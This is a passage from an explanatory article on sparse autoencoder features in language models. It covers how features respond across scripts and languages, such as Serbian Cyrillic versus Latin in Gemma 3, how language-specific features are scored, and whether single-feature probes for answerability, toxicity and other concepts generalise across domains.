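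Karne ran all 3,600 texts through Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and recorded which features fired on the last token. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope 2, a public set with one for each of the model's 62 layers. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features. At layer 31, about 22 features fired per text.

The table gives the Jaccard overlaps, averaged over all layers. The last column converts each overlap *J* into the share of one text's features that also fired on the other. If both texts activate the same number of features, this share is 2*J*/(1 + *J*).

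| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Features in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

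The English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, yet they share over half their features, compared with about a quarter for unrelated sentences. Their overlap reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. This is good evidence that many features respond to something other than particular words or letters. Features for sentence endings probably account for some of the overlap between unrelated pairs, since nearly all the sentences end in a full stop.

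The first three rows don't give a general ranking of script, wording and language. Karne tested wording in English, which the model has probably seen most, so a Serbian paraphrase might share fewer features with its original. A translation also changes the wording, so the third row doesn't completely isolate language. Serbian and Russian are both Slavic, so Serbian could share fewer features with an unrelated language such as Thai.

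Only the script comparison changes a single variable, and even there about one feature in six differs. Tokenization is an obvious possible cause, because Gemma splits Serbian into 2.3 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 2.0 in Latin. Karne found that the difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between sentences, and concluded that tokenization isn't the cause. This rules out the number of extra tokens as an important factor, but the two alphabets also produce different tokens, and the correlation doesn't measure the effect of that.

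The numbers depend on the model and autoencoder. In Llama 3.1 8B, with autoencoders from Llama Scope, the mean overlap between the two Serbian scripts was only 0.48. Karne reports the same overall pattern, with overlap between texts of the same meaning well above its baseline. However, 0.48 is within the range of 0.4 to 0.6 reported for English paraphrases in that model, so changing the alphabet may not always matter less than changing the wording.

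### Testing the labels

Karne then tested features one at a time. For each sentence, Karne considered only features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Karne looked up each feature's label on Neuronpedia, which had labels for four of the layers, and discarded the feature if another language model judged that the label described a language or surface form instead of content. The remaining labels included "musical instruments", "tourism" and "diseases and conditions".

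If such a label is right, the feature should fire on every version of the sentence. The miss rate is the share of feature-sentence pairs in which it doesn't. Layer 53 had 1,392 pairs involving 555 features.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
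| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features failed to fire on Serbian Cyrillic sentences nearly five times as often as on English paraphrases. They still fired on about 65% of the Cyrillic sentences, compared with 4% of unrelated ones, so they usually responded to the same content despite the change in language and script. But someone using one of these features to find Serbian texts on its subject would miss about a third of them.

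The result changed little when Karne repeated the test with labels from a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which gave a ratio between the scripts of 1.36 at layer 53. The result also did not depend on one topic. When Karne divided the sentences by topic and combined the four layers, Cyrillic had the higher miss rate in travel, science, history, politics and culture, with ratios between 1.14 and 1.23.

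### How the selection widens the gap between languages

The selection rule favours English and Russian over Serbian. The features had already fired on one English and one Russian version of each sentence, and the test then used other versions in the same languages.

A hypothetical case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a feature fires on 80% of 1,000 relevant sentences in each of English, Russian and Serbian, its misses in each language are independent of its misses in the others, and paraphrasing never changes whether it fires. The test includes only the 640 sentences on which the feature fires in both English and Russian, so its miss rate on the English paraphrases and Russian originals is zero. In Serbian it misses 128 of the 640, or 20%. The test therefore shows a 20-point gap for a feature that is equally sensitive in all three languages.

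Karne therefore treats the gap between Serbian and the other languages as an upper bound. It is unknown how much of the gap comes from how the features were selected. Choosing features on Serbian and Russian sentences and testing them on English ones would help measure this.

The difference between the two Serbian scripts deserves more confidence than Karne's larger headline factor of four between Serbian and English. Selection used an English text in Latin script and a Russian text in Cyrillic, but no Serbian text in either script. In the invented example, a feature that responded equally to both Serbian scripts would miss 128 sentences in each, giving a ratio of 1. The measured ratio at layer 53 was 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48, so selection is unlikely to explain the difference.

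### Is the concept in the sentence?

The test assumes that a sentence contains a feature's concept if the feature fires on it in both English and Russian. Karne checked this assumption by reading 60 of the missed pairs. The labels at least partly described the features' top-activating examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' unclear demands.

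In the other 42% of these pairs, if the label is taken literally, the feature should not have fired on the Serbian sentence, and the error was that it fired on the English and Russian versions. Many of the misses are therefore evidence that the label describes only part of what makes the feature fire, so the miss rate is not simply one minus the feature's sensitivity to its labelled concept. The sample is small, and Karne, the only annotator, knew which script each feature had missed.

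The comparison between scripts doesn't depend on this judgement, because the two Serbian versions of a sentence have the same words in the same order. If a feature fires on one version and not the other, it is sensitive to the alphabet, even if its label is wrong.

### What the last token leaves out

The last token, the only one counted under Karne's rule, was usually a full stop. One sentence describes Timbuktu as a poor town and ends by saying that it has an airport. At layer 16, a feature labelled "airport" fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. The test would have recorded a miss even if the feature had been active on the Serbian word for "airport" and inactive by the full stop.

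The rule therefore measures whether information is still present in a particular form at the end of the sentence, which is stricter than requiring the feature to fire somewhere in it. Word order also matters, because a concept in the last phrase of an English sentence may come near the beginning of the Serbian translation, leaving more tokens over which the activation can fade. Word order can't explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts, but the additional tokens in Cyrillic could contribute to it.

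Karne tried two other ways of pooling activations when comparing whole sets of features. Averaging over all tokens kept the four comparisons in the same order, but the results varied erratically between layers. The maximum was useless because the overlap was close to 1 for every pair, including unrelated ones. The special marker at the start of each input could have caused this, if Karne included it. A fairer test for single features would leave out the marker and count a feature as firing if it exceeded a threshold anywhere in the sentence.

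### Rare forms and deeper layers

Karne attributes the misses to features working best on the forms that the model saw most in training. English is the main language of 40–45% of the pages in recent snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Russian accounts for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. A 2016 estimate suggests that Serbian text online is about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. The average miss rate rises as these shares fall, from 10% for English and 15% for Russian to 22% for Serbian Latin and 26% for Serbian Cyrillic.

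This is plausible but weakly tested. The figures describe the mix of languages on the web, which may differ from the mix in Gemma's training data. Selection also favoured the two most common languages, which would help produce this order anyway. Comparing the two Serbian scripts avoids that problem, but it is only one test. Other languages written in two scripts could provide more comparisons.

Results from smaller models fit the explanation in part. The following rates use Gemini's labels and the deepest layer tested in each model.

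| Model | English paraphrase | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Difference between scripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 49.4% | 58.2% | 8.8 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.0% | 27.9% | 37.3% | 9.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% | 8.0 points |

The larger models' features missed far fewer Serbian sentences, while the miss rate for English showed no clear trend. The difference in miss rate between the scripts barely changed. The ratio grew from 1.18 to 1.36, but only because misses in Latin script became rarer.

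The table of miss rates by layer also shows that the gap between English and Serbian grows with depth. One possible reason is that the features tested at layer 16 fired on about 22% of unrelated sentences, compared with about 5% for those tested at layer 53, so some of the layer 16 successes in Serbian were probably accidental. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also grew with Gemini's labels, where the rate for unrelated sentences was between 13% and 19% at every layer.

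Karne suggests that the later layers specialise in particular surface forms as the model prepares its output. *RomanLens* (2025) is consistent with this. It finds that when a model translates into a language with a non-Latin script, words of that language emerge one or two layers earlier if the translation is romanised (written in Latin letters). The choice of script seems to matter most in the late layers, though this result concerns the words the model is about to produce rather than SAE features.

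### Features that track a language

Some features should stop firing when the language changes, because they respond to the language itself. Deng and colleagues look for them with a score called monolinguality. Let *μ*ₛᴸ be the average activation of feature *s* on text in language *L*. With *K* languages, the score is the difference between this average and the mean of the averages for the other languages:

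$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L}\mu_s^I$$

They calculated it on the first 100 sentences of a FLORES collection in ten languages. The sentences are translations of one another, so differences in topic largely cancel out. In most languages, one feature per layer scored far above the rest.

A feature can score high without being specific to one language. Suppose a feature has an average activation of 10 in French, 9 in Spanish and 0 in eight other languages. Its score is 9 for French and 7.9 for Spanish. A second feature with an average of 5 in French and 0 everywhere else scores only 5 for French, although, unlike the first, it separates French from all the other languages. In practice, the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish in six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

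Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, use how often a feature fires instead of how strongly. Their method, SAE-LAPE, adapts a measure that other researchers had developed for neurons. For each language *k*, it calculates *p*ₖ, the share of tokens on which the feature is active. It divides these shares by their sum, so that the results *p*′ₖ add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

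$$H = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

Entropy is 0 if the feature fires in only one language and highest if it fires equally often in all of them (2.3 for ten languages). The second feature in the example above would score 0. If the first fired on 40% of French tokens and 36% of Spanish ones, it would score 0.69, so entropy ranks the two correctly.

Entropy alone would also give a perfect score to a feature that fired on one French token in a million. SAE-LAPE therefore requires a feature to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language. To count as specific to that language, it must also fire less than half as often in every other language. Andrylie and colleagues applied these rules to 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B and found 540 language-specific features among about two million. Most were in the middle and late layers, while features shared by nine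 or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

Counting which language's features fired most often identified the language of new texts almost as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool. That supports the selection, but some features also responded to other languages. A feature selected for Japanese was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words, and a Turkish one also fired on verb endings common in Romance languages. Someone who labelled the Japanese feature from its strongest examples might well call it Bulgarian. The choice of text may also have introduced errors, because Andrylie and colleagues combined up to three datasets per language, and not all of them cover every language. A feature for the style of one dataset could therefore look like a feature for the languages it includes.

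Neither score can detect a concept feature that works in only one language. A feature for political leaders that fired only in English might be active on 1% of English tokens. SAE-LAPE would exclude it for firing too rarely, and the feature's average activation would be too low for a high monolinguality score. Detecting it requires sentences about political leaders in several languages, so a test like Karne's is also needed.

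### Why romanised text looks so different

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the high overlap between the Serbian scripts. They used a standard program to convert FLORES+ sentences in languages such as Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean into Latin letters. They then ran a version of SAE-LAPE separately on the native and romanised texts and compared the features it selected.

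In Llama 3.2 1B, the Jaccard overlap was typically below 0.3, and it was close to zero between romanised text and English. Even two romanised versions of Hindi, one with accents and other marks and one without, produced largely different sets of features. The separation remained in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters that could translate romanised text reasonably well, so a failure to understand the text can't fully explain it.

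Selecting features separately for each version adds some noise. A feature active on 10.5% of tokens in the native script and 9.5% in the romanised text would pass the threshold only in the native script, although its behaviour barely changed. Another experiment in the study suggests that such borderline cases aren't the main cause of the difference between versions. When Verma and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence and selected features again, the overlap with the original selection often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The selected features seem to depend more on which characters and tokens appear than on their order.

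The two studies can both be right because they count different features. Karne counted every feature that fired on a sentence's last token. Verma and colleagues counted only the features that SAE-LAPE selected, which are active in almost every text in one language and rarely active in others. This excludes features for airports or diseases, which fire too rarely and may fire in every language.

Suppose a sentence activates 20 features in each of two scripts. Eighteen respond to its content and fire in both scripts. The other two respond to the script, so a different two fire in each. The full sets share 18 of 22 distinct features, an overlap of 0.82, but the overlap between the script features is zero. The same pair of texts therefore gives one number that fits Karne's result and another that fits the result of Verma and colleagues.

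Karne offers another explanation, that romanising a text makes it less natural as well as changing its script, because romanised text is largely synthetic, unlike Serbian in either alphabet. This is truer of some languages than others. *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (2020) reports that people commonly type Hindi, Urdu and other South Asian languages in Latin letters. But they spell words roughly as they sound, and the same Hindi character can become "sam" in one word and "san" in another. A program that converts each character by fixed rules produces different spellings, so a model may have seen plenty of romanised Hindi but little that looks like the test sentences.

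The autoencoders also differed. Those in the romanisation study took as input the output of the feed-forward network, one component of each layer. Karne's took the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds, so they could also pick up information from earlier layers and from the attention heads, which move information between tokens. No one has yet run both analyses on the same autoencoders and texts. Applying SAE-LAPE to the two Serbian versions would show whether it selects the features that change with the alphabet.

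Other evidence suggests that models handle script partly separately from language. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) identified the attention heads most important for choosing between native and Latin script in Hindi and in Arabic. The two sets overlapped heavily, although the languages are unrelated and use different scripts. Changing the activations of heads found using Arabic also switched the script of the model's Russian output. If SAE features reflect the same division, a feature for diseases could keep firing when the alphabet changes, while different alphabet features fire. Karne's miss rates show that the separation is incomplete, because features with content labels also respond differently to the same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic script.

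## Does a feature chosen in one domain still work as a detector in another?

Karne started from labelled features and looked for sentences on which they failed. Someone who wants to detect toxic messages or unanswerable questions usually starts instead with texts labelled as having or lacking that property. They search the autoencoder for the feature that best separates the two groups, then run it on texts from other domains. This method doesn't use the feature's own label, so a badly worded label can't explain a failure.

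### Single-feature probes

A single-feature probe is a classifier that uses the activation of only one feature. Heindrich and colleagues build theirs by linear regression. Each text has a target of 1 if it belongs to the group they want to detect and 0 if it doesn't, and for feature *i* they fit a slope and an intercept:

$$\hat{y} = a_i f_i(\mathbf{x}) + b_i$$

The probe flags a text if *ŷ* is above 0.5. The best feature is chosen by five-fold cross-validation, which fits the slope and intercept on four fifths of the labelled texts, measures accuracy on the remaining fifth, and repeats until each fifth has been the test set. The chosen feature then keeps its slope and intercept in every new domain.

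This rule amounts to a threshold on the activation. If there are as many positive texts as negative ones, the regression line reaches 0.5 halfway between the two groups' average activations. A feature that averages 4 on positive texts and 0 on negative ones then has a threshold of 2.

A single feature is usually compared with a linear probe, which learns a weight for every entry of the activation vector. The probe has far more parameters to fit, so it should do better on texts like those it was trained on. The single feature may transfer better to other domains because the autoencoder learned its direction without labels, which leaves less room to fit the quirks of one labeled dataset.

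A feature chosen on one dataset can still reflect that dataset's quirks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a feature that separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82. It fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so the feature would probably be useless on a dataset without this difference. Another feature identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.78, but it seemed to respond to strings of numbers.

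### A weaker signal or a lost one

A probe can fail in a new domain for two reasons, which need different fixes. The invented feature below has a threshold of 2, which suits the first domain. In each domain, five texts contain the concept and five don't. The five without it always have activations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.2.

| | Activations on texts with the concept | Average | Sensitivity | Accuracy | AUC |
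| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First domain | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Second domain | 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.5 | 0% | 50% | 1 |
| Third domain | 0, 0, 0, 3.5, 4 | 1.5 | 40% | 70% | 0.64 |

In the second domain the probe misses every positive text. But each of them has a higher activation than any negative text, so the ranking is perfect, and lowering the threshold to 1 would fix the probe. A few labelled texts from the new domain would be enough to find that out. In the third domain the average is the same, but three of the positive texts look like negative ones, and lowering the threshold to 1 would change nothing.

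Accuracy is higher in the third domain than in the second, so accuracy alone would mislead anyone deciding where the probe is worth fixing. AUC ranks the two domains correctly, but it ignores thresholds, so it doesn't show that the probe detects no positives in the second domain at its current threshold.

The autoencoder's threshold can turn the milder failure into the worse one. Suppose the activations in the table are the values before the function σ, and σ is a JumpReLU with a threshold of 2. All the values in the second domain then become zero, and the AUC drops to 0.5. The ranking can still be recovered from the values before σ, but a feature's activation is usually defined as the value after σ.

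### Can the model answer the question?

Heindrich and colleagues applied single-feature probes to answerability, the concept behind the unfinished equations and the little-known names described earlier. They used a version of Gemma 2 trained to follow instructions, with autoencoders of about 131,000 features at layers 20 and 31, and read each feature at the last token. For the search they took 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. Half of the questions had an answer in the passage. They kept another 1,800 for testing and added four other datasets:

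- 484 questions in the style of SQuAD, from a dataset called IDK
- 2,000 yes-or-no questions about passages, from BoolQ
- 2,000 sets of equations
- 600 questions about the ages of celebrities and of people with invented names

On new SQuAD questions, the best features at layer 31 had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for linear probes. Results varied widely across the other datasets. Several features and the linear probe did well on the equations. A few features matched the linear probe on IDK, and a few did well on celebrities, where the linear probe did badly. The features did poorly on BoolQ. In a report to Manifund, which helped fund the work, Heindrich wrote that some features beat the linear probe on particular pairs of datasets and others were close to random. No feature was reliably better than the linear probe across all the new datasets.

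Linear probes were also unstable. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten on different samples of SQuAD questions, and although the probes had similar directions, their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. Small differences in direction that hardly matter on SQuAD can evidently matter much more elsewhere. Five rephrasings of the SQuAD prompt made little difference to either kind of probe, so the wording of the instructions wasn't the problem.

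When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a feature for each one with an accuracy above 0.8. The good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities at layer 20 were not the ones the SQuAD search had selected. They conclude that the standard search can easily fail even when good features are available.

Luck can't explain those good features, because the best of 131,000 unrelated features would reach an accuracy of only about 0.59 on 600 balanced examples. But they may not be features for answerability. The celebrity dataset contrasts popular actors with random combinations of common names, so a feature for famous people would be enough to separate them. For the equations, a feature for whether a letter has appeared before would be enough. The results would be the same whether each dataset had its own shortcut or the search had overlooked a general feature.

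Two further experiments make a general answerability feature look less likely, though they don't rule it out. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Searching for features on BoolQ instead of SQuAD gave considerably worse results. BoolQ's unanswerable questions were made by pairing a question with the passage for a similar one, so a feature could succeed by detecting that the question and passage don't match. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder's training objective is partly responsible, as is feature splitting, which would divide answerability among several narrower features.

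Some of the failures may also be due to the threshold. The probes kept the slope and intercept fitted on SQuAD, and the study reports accuracy, so a score near 0.5 could mean either that the feature no longer ranked positive examples above negative ones or that it still did but its activations were weaker. Most of the main results use the values before the activation function σ. With the values after σ, the search found fewer relevant features because many were inactive, but the overall results were similar. Reporting AUC alongside accuracy would show how much a new threshold could recover.

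A more promising search would use several domains at once, picking the feature with the highest worst-case accuracy across four of the datasets and then testing it on the fifth. A feature for famous people would fail on the equations and be ruled out. If every feature were ruled out, that would be better evidence against a general answerability feature than the failure of features chosen on SQuAD.

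Heindrich reports that features for cybersecurity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias, which the project studied first, also generalised inconsistently, even across examples from the same domain, and that this prompted the study of answerability. Answerability may still be an unusually hard case, because it depends on the relation between a question and what the model has read or knows.

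### Eight shifted datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison, using 113 classification datasets and Gemma 2 9B. For eight of the datasets they also had test texts that differed from the training texts in a known way:

- Three tests changed the language. In one, the task was to recognise the phrase "living room", and the test texts were in French.
- Three tests were about historical figures, such as whether a person was a politician. Here the researchers altered the way the names were written or substituted cartoon characters.
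- Two used existing, deliberately extreme versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment.

For each probe in this comparison, the researchers selected several features whose average activations differed most between the two groups, then fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with ordinary logistic regression on the whole activation vector, using 300 shifted examples per dataset. Ordinary logistic regression did better overall. With so few examples, an AUC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.05, so a small gap on a single dataset is weak evidence. But the overall result agrees with that of Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who found that linear probes were also better at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts of a kind not seen in training.

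The SAE probes might have failed because they included irrelevant features, or because the relevant features stopped working. To test which, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the eight chosen features by the relevance of their labels on three tasks with poor results. For the "living room" task, the top feature was about living rooms and the bottom one was about equipment for scientific experiments. Using only the top feature raised the AUC by 0.024 on that task and by 0.052 on the entailment task. Both gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

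The living-room feature shows what was. Its AUC was 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was less active on every translation than on the English, and it didn't fire on the French at all. Because the AUC ignores thresholds, this is a loss of ranking, as in the third domain of the table. If the feature never fired on French texts without the phrase and fired on a share *s* of those with it, then

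$$\text{AUC} = s + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{s}{2}$$

and an AUC of 0.64 gives *s* = 0.28. The feature would miss 72% of the French texts, about twice the miss rate that Karne found for Serbian Cyrillic. Kantamneni and colleagues chose this task because the SAE probe did badly on it, so it isn't a typical case.

The researchers also found a case that seems to favour single features. A feature that responds to ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a grammar dataset, and many of the disputed sentences did look ungrammatical. The researchers took the majority vote of three language models as the correct answer, which overturned about a quarter of the labels. On the overturned examples, the single feature beat both a probe using 128 features and ordinary logistic regression.

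All three classifiers had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels, so if the feature did better on the overturned examples, it must have done worse on the rest. A weaker fit to the original labels would produce the same pattern, because a classifier that reproduced those labels perfectly would get every overturned example wrong. The result therefore doesn't establish that a feature whose direction doesn't depend on the labels has the real advantage of being less likely to reproduce their errors.

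### When many features do better

Classifiers that use large numbers of features have had more success. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect toxic text in five languages, including English, Spanish and Russian. They summed each feature's activations over all the tokens in a text, set each total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression to all the features.

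Classifiers trained on English still worked in other languages, but their F1 scores were 15–20% lower than those of classifiers trained on the test language. Translating the texts into English first did not beat training in the original language. The best results came from using every feature, but a small selection of features gave a higher and steadier F1 on average. That average covers many combinations of language, layer and model, including some that transferred badly.

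Gallifant and colleagues note that their results conflict with those of Kantamneni and colleagues, and suggest that differences in task and feature selection may explain the conflict. Pooling is another likely reason, because Gallifant and colleagues' SAE classifiers used every token while the linear probes used only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on 60 datasets. SAE probes restricted to the last token beat the standard methods 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each feature's maximum over the text, but fell to 8.7% once the competing probes could also use every token.

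*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary note from Anthropic by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, tested classifiers for text about biological weapons. According to Heindrich and colleagues, the features could generalise well to other languages in some settings, but could perform worse when the training data for the model, autoencoder and probe differed in format. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that features related to refusing harmful requests helped linear probes generalise to unfamiliar adversarial prompts.

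Image models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers have collections of images that show the same objects in different styles. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and tested them on four other collections. For each of three image models, the table gives the accuracy with the model's original vectors, then with SAE features.

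| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs | 83.2% → 83.8% | 79.7% → 81.9% | 80.1% → 78.3% |
| New photographs | 75.0% → 75.5% | 70.2% → 72.5% | 68.6% → 66.4% |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2% → 63.4% | 53.5% → 53.8% | 28.8% → 25.4% |
| Deliberately hard photographs | 58.2% → 61.8% | 42.1% → 39.6% | 5.0% → 2.6% |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2% → 66.3% | 57.5% → 55.8% | 27.3% → 23.2% |

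SAE features raised accuracy in only five of the twelve comparisons with shifted images, although Olson and colleagues conclude that the features improve generalisation to new kinds of image. With DINOv2, the features raised accuracy on hard photographs and sketches but lowered it by nearly nine points on artistic images. Olson and colleagues attribute ResNet's poor results to the fact that it was trained only on ImageNet. They also acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the classifiers that used the original vectors.

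None of these successes shows that any individual feature transfers. A classifier with thousands of features can keep working after many of them stop activating, because others may still carry the information. The English-trained toxicity classifier could rely partly on features for particular English insults, which would be useless in Russian, and partly on features for hostility in general, but its F1 score doesn't show which features its predictions depended on.

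### New combinations of known concepts

A new domain often combines things that appeared only separately in the autoencoder's training data. That data may include plenty of uncertainty in news reports and plenty of clinical shorthand, but little uncertainty expressed in clinical shorthand. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that sparse autoencoders have particular trouble with such combinations.

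Part of the trouble comes from the encoder. An example with three concepts and activation vectors of two entries shows how. Let the directions for the concepts be

$$\mathbf{d}_A = (1, 0) \qquad \mathbf{d}_B = (0, 1) \qquad \mathbf{d}_C = (-1, -1)$$

and let *a*, *b* and *c* be the strengths of the concepts in a text. The activation vector is then (*a* − *c*, *b* − *c*). Suppose that every training text contains either A and B or B and C. An encoder that reads the first entry and sets negative values to zero detects A perfectly. When A and B are present, the first entry is *a*. When B and C are present, it is −*c*, so the feature stays silent.

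Suppose a text contains A and C, at strengths 5 and 3. The first entry is 5 − 3 = 2, so the feature for A fires at 2 instead of 5. If C had a strength of 6, the first entry would be −1 and the feature would not fire. These errors occur even though the decoder directions are exactly right and A is strongly present, because the encoder learned a rule that holds only for the combinations in its training data. No other choice of weights would help, because a single weighted sum followed by ReLU can't give the right value for both A with B and A with C.

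Sparse coding replaces the encoder with a separate calculation for each activation vector. Given the vector **x** and a matrix **W** whose columns are the feature directions (the dictionary), it looks for the activations **h** that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

This has the same form as the autoencoder's loss, but it is solved afresh for each input, so the result doesn't depend on which combinations were common in training. For the vector (2, −3) in the example, strengths of 5 for A and 3 for C give an exact reconstruction with a total of 8. If activations can't be negative, as in a sparse autoencoder, every other exact reconstruction has a higher total, such as 11 for strengths of 6, 1 and 4 for A, B and C. With that restriction and a very small penalty, sparse coding therefore finds essentially the right answer. However, it takes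 many steps for each vector, while an encoder takes only one.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts, always more than the number of entries in the activation vectors. They withheld some combinations of concepts from training, then used the recovered activations to predict whether one particular concept was strongly present. Sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the withheld combinations regardless of the number of concepts, so the vectors contained enough information to detect the concept in new combinations.

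The example above shows how an encoder can fail even with a perfect dictionary. Real language models don't come with a true dictionary, and in these experiments learning one was the greater difficulty. When the researchers kept an autoencoder's learned dictionary and replaced only its encoder with sparse coding, recovery did not meaningfully improve. Many of the learned directions were substantially wrong, and better encoding can't make up for that.

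Sparse coding can also learn its own dictionary, by alternating between estimating the activations and adjusting the directions. With up to 500 concepts, its accuracy on the withheld combinations was 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With 100 concepts, the correlation between the recovered and true strengths rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 examples, while the autoencoders did worse than the linear probes at every amount of data. But sparse coding's advantage disappeared at larger sizes. With 5,000 concepts, the directions it learned had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. Autoencoders for language models usually have at least 16,000 features, far more than the sizes at which sparse coding clearly did better.

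Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features. Sparse coding with its own dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy on eight text classification tasks, against 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for a linear probe. These tests used the same kinds of text as the training data. The researchers note that no public natural-language benchmark includes a test set of known concept combinations kept out of training, so the advantage on new combinations remains untested outside artificial data.

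The living-room feature could be an example of this problem if English text about living rooms and French text on other subjects were common in the autoencoder's training data but French text about living rooms was rare. It would behave the same way if the autoencoder had learned a separate feature for the French phrase. Running sparse coding on the French sentences with the existing dictionary would help to distinguish these explanations. If sparse coding activates the feature, the encoder had missed it. Otherwise, the dictionary represents the French phrase in some other way, and a researcher who wants to detect living rooms in both languages needs more than one feature.

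## How can a concept be told apart from the words and style that accompany it?

Testing a feature in more domains helps only if the other things that might make it fire vary between those domains. Some cues accompany a concept almost everywhere. When a language model reasons step by step, it tends to write "wait", "therefore" and "first, I need to", whether the problem concerns algebra, contract law or a skin rash. A feature that fired on those phrases would look like a feature for reasoning in all three domains, and testing it in a fourth domain where the same phrases appear would not reveal the mistake.

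Suppose a feature fires at these rates in every domain:

| | Cue phrase present | Cue phrase absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages with reasoning | 95% | 8% |
| Passages without reasoning | 90% | 1% |

If 98% of the passages with reasoning contain a cue phrase and only 2% of the others do, the feature's sensitivity to reasoning is 93% and its specificity is 97%, even though it responds to the phrases and hardly at all to the reasoning. In the earlier example, splitting the sample exposed the question-and-answer confound because many of the medical pages had a different format. Here, a sample of 100 passages with reasoning would include only about two without a cue phrase, which is too few to measure the feature's 8% response rate on such passages. Researchers have to create the rare combinations themselves, by adding the cue to text that lacks the concept and removing it from text that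 has it.

### A hundred candidates for "reasoning"

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) made both changes in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Earlier researchers had compared feature activations on chain-of-thought text, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, with activations on other text. They interpreted the features whose activations differed most as reasoning features.

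Ma and colleagues set three criteria for interpreting a feature as a reasoning feature. It must activate reliably on reasoning and much less on other text (reasoning specificity). It must not activate on phrases typical of reasoning when no reasoning is present (non-spurious correlation). Its activation must stay about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic (semantic invariance).

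They took 1,000 passages of reasoning from either s1K-1.1, a collection of worked solutions to hard mathematics problems, or General Inquiry, which covers questions on many subjects. They compared these with 1,000 passages of general text from the Pile. Each passage had at most 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's maximum activation per passage, ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, and kept the top 100.

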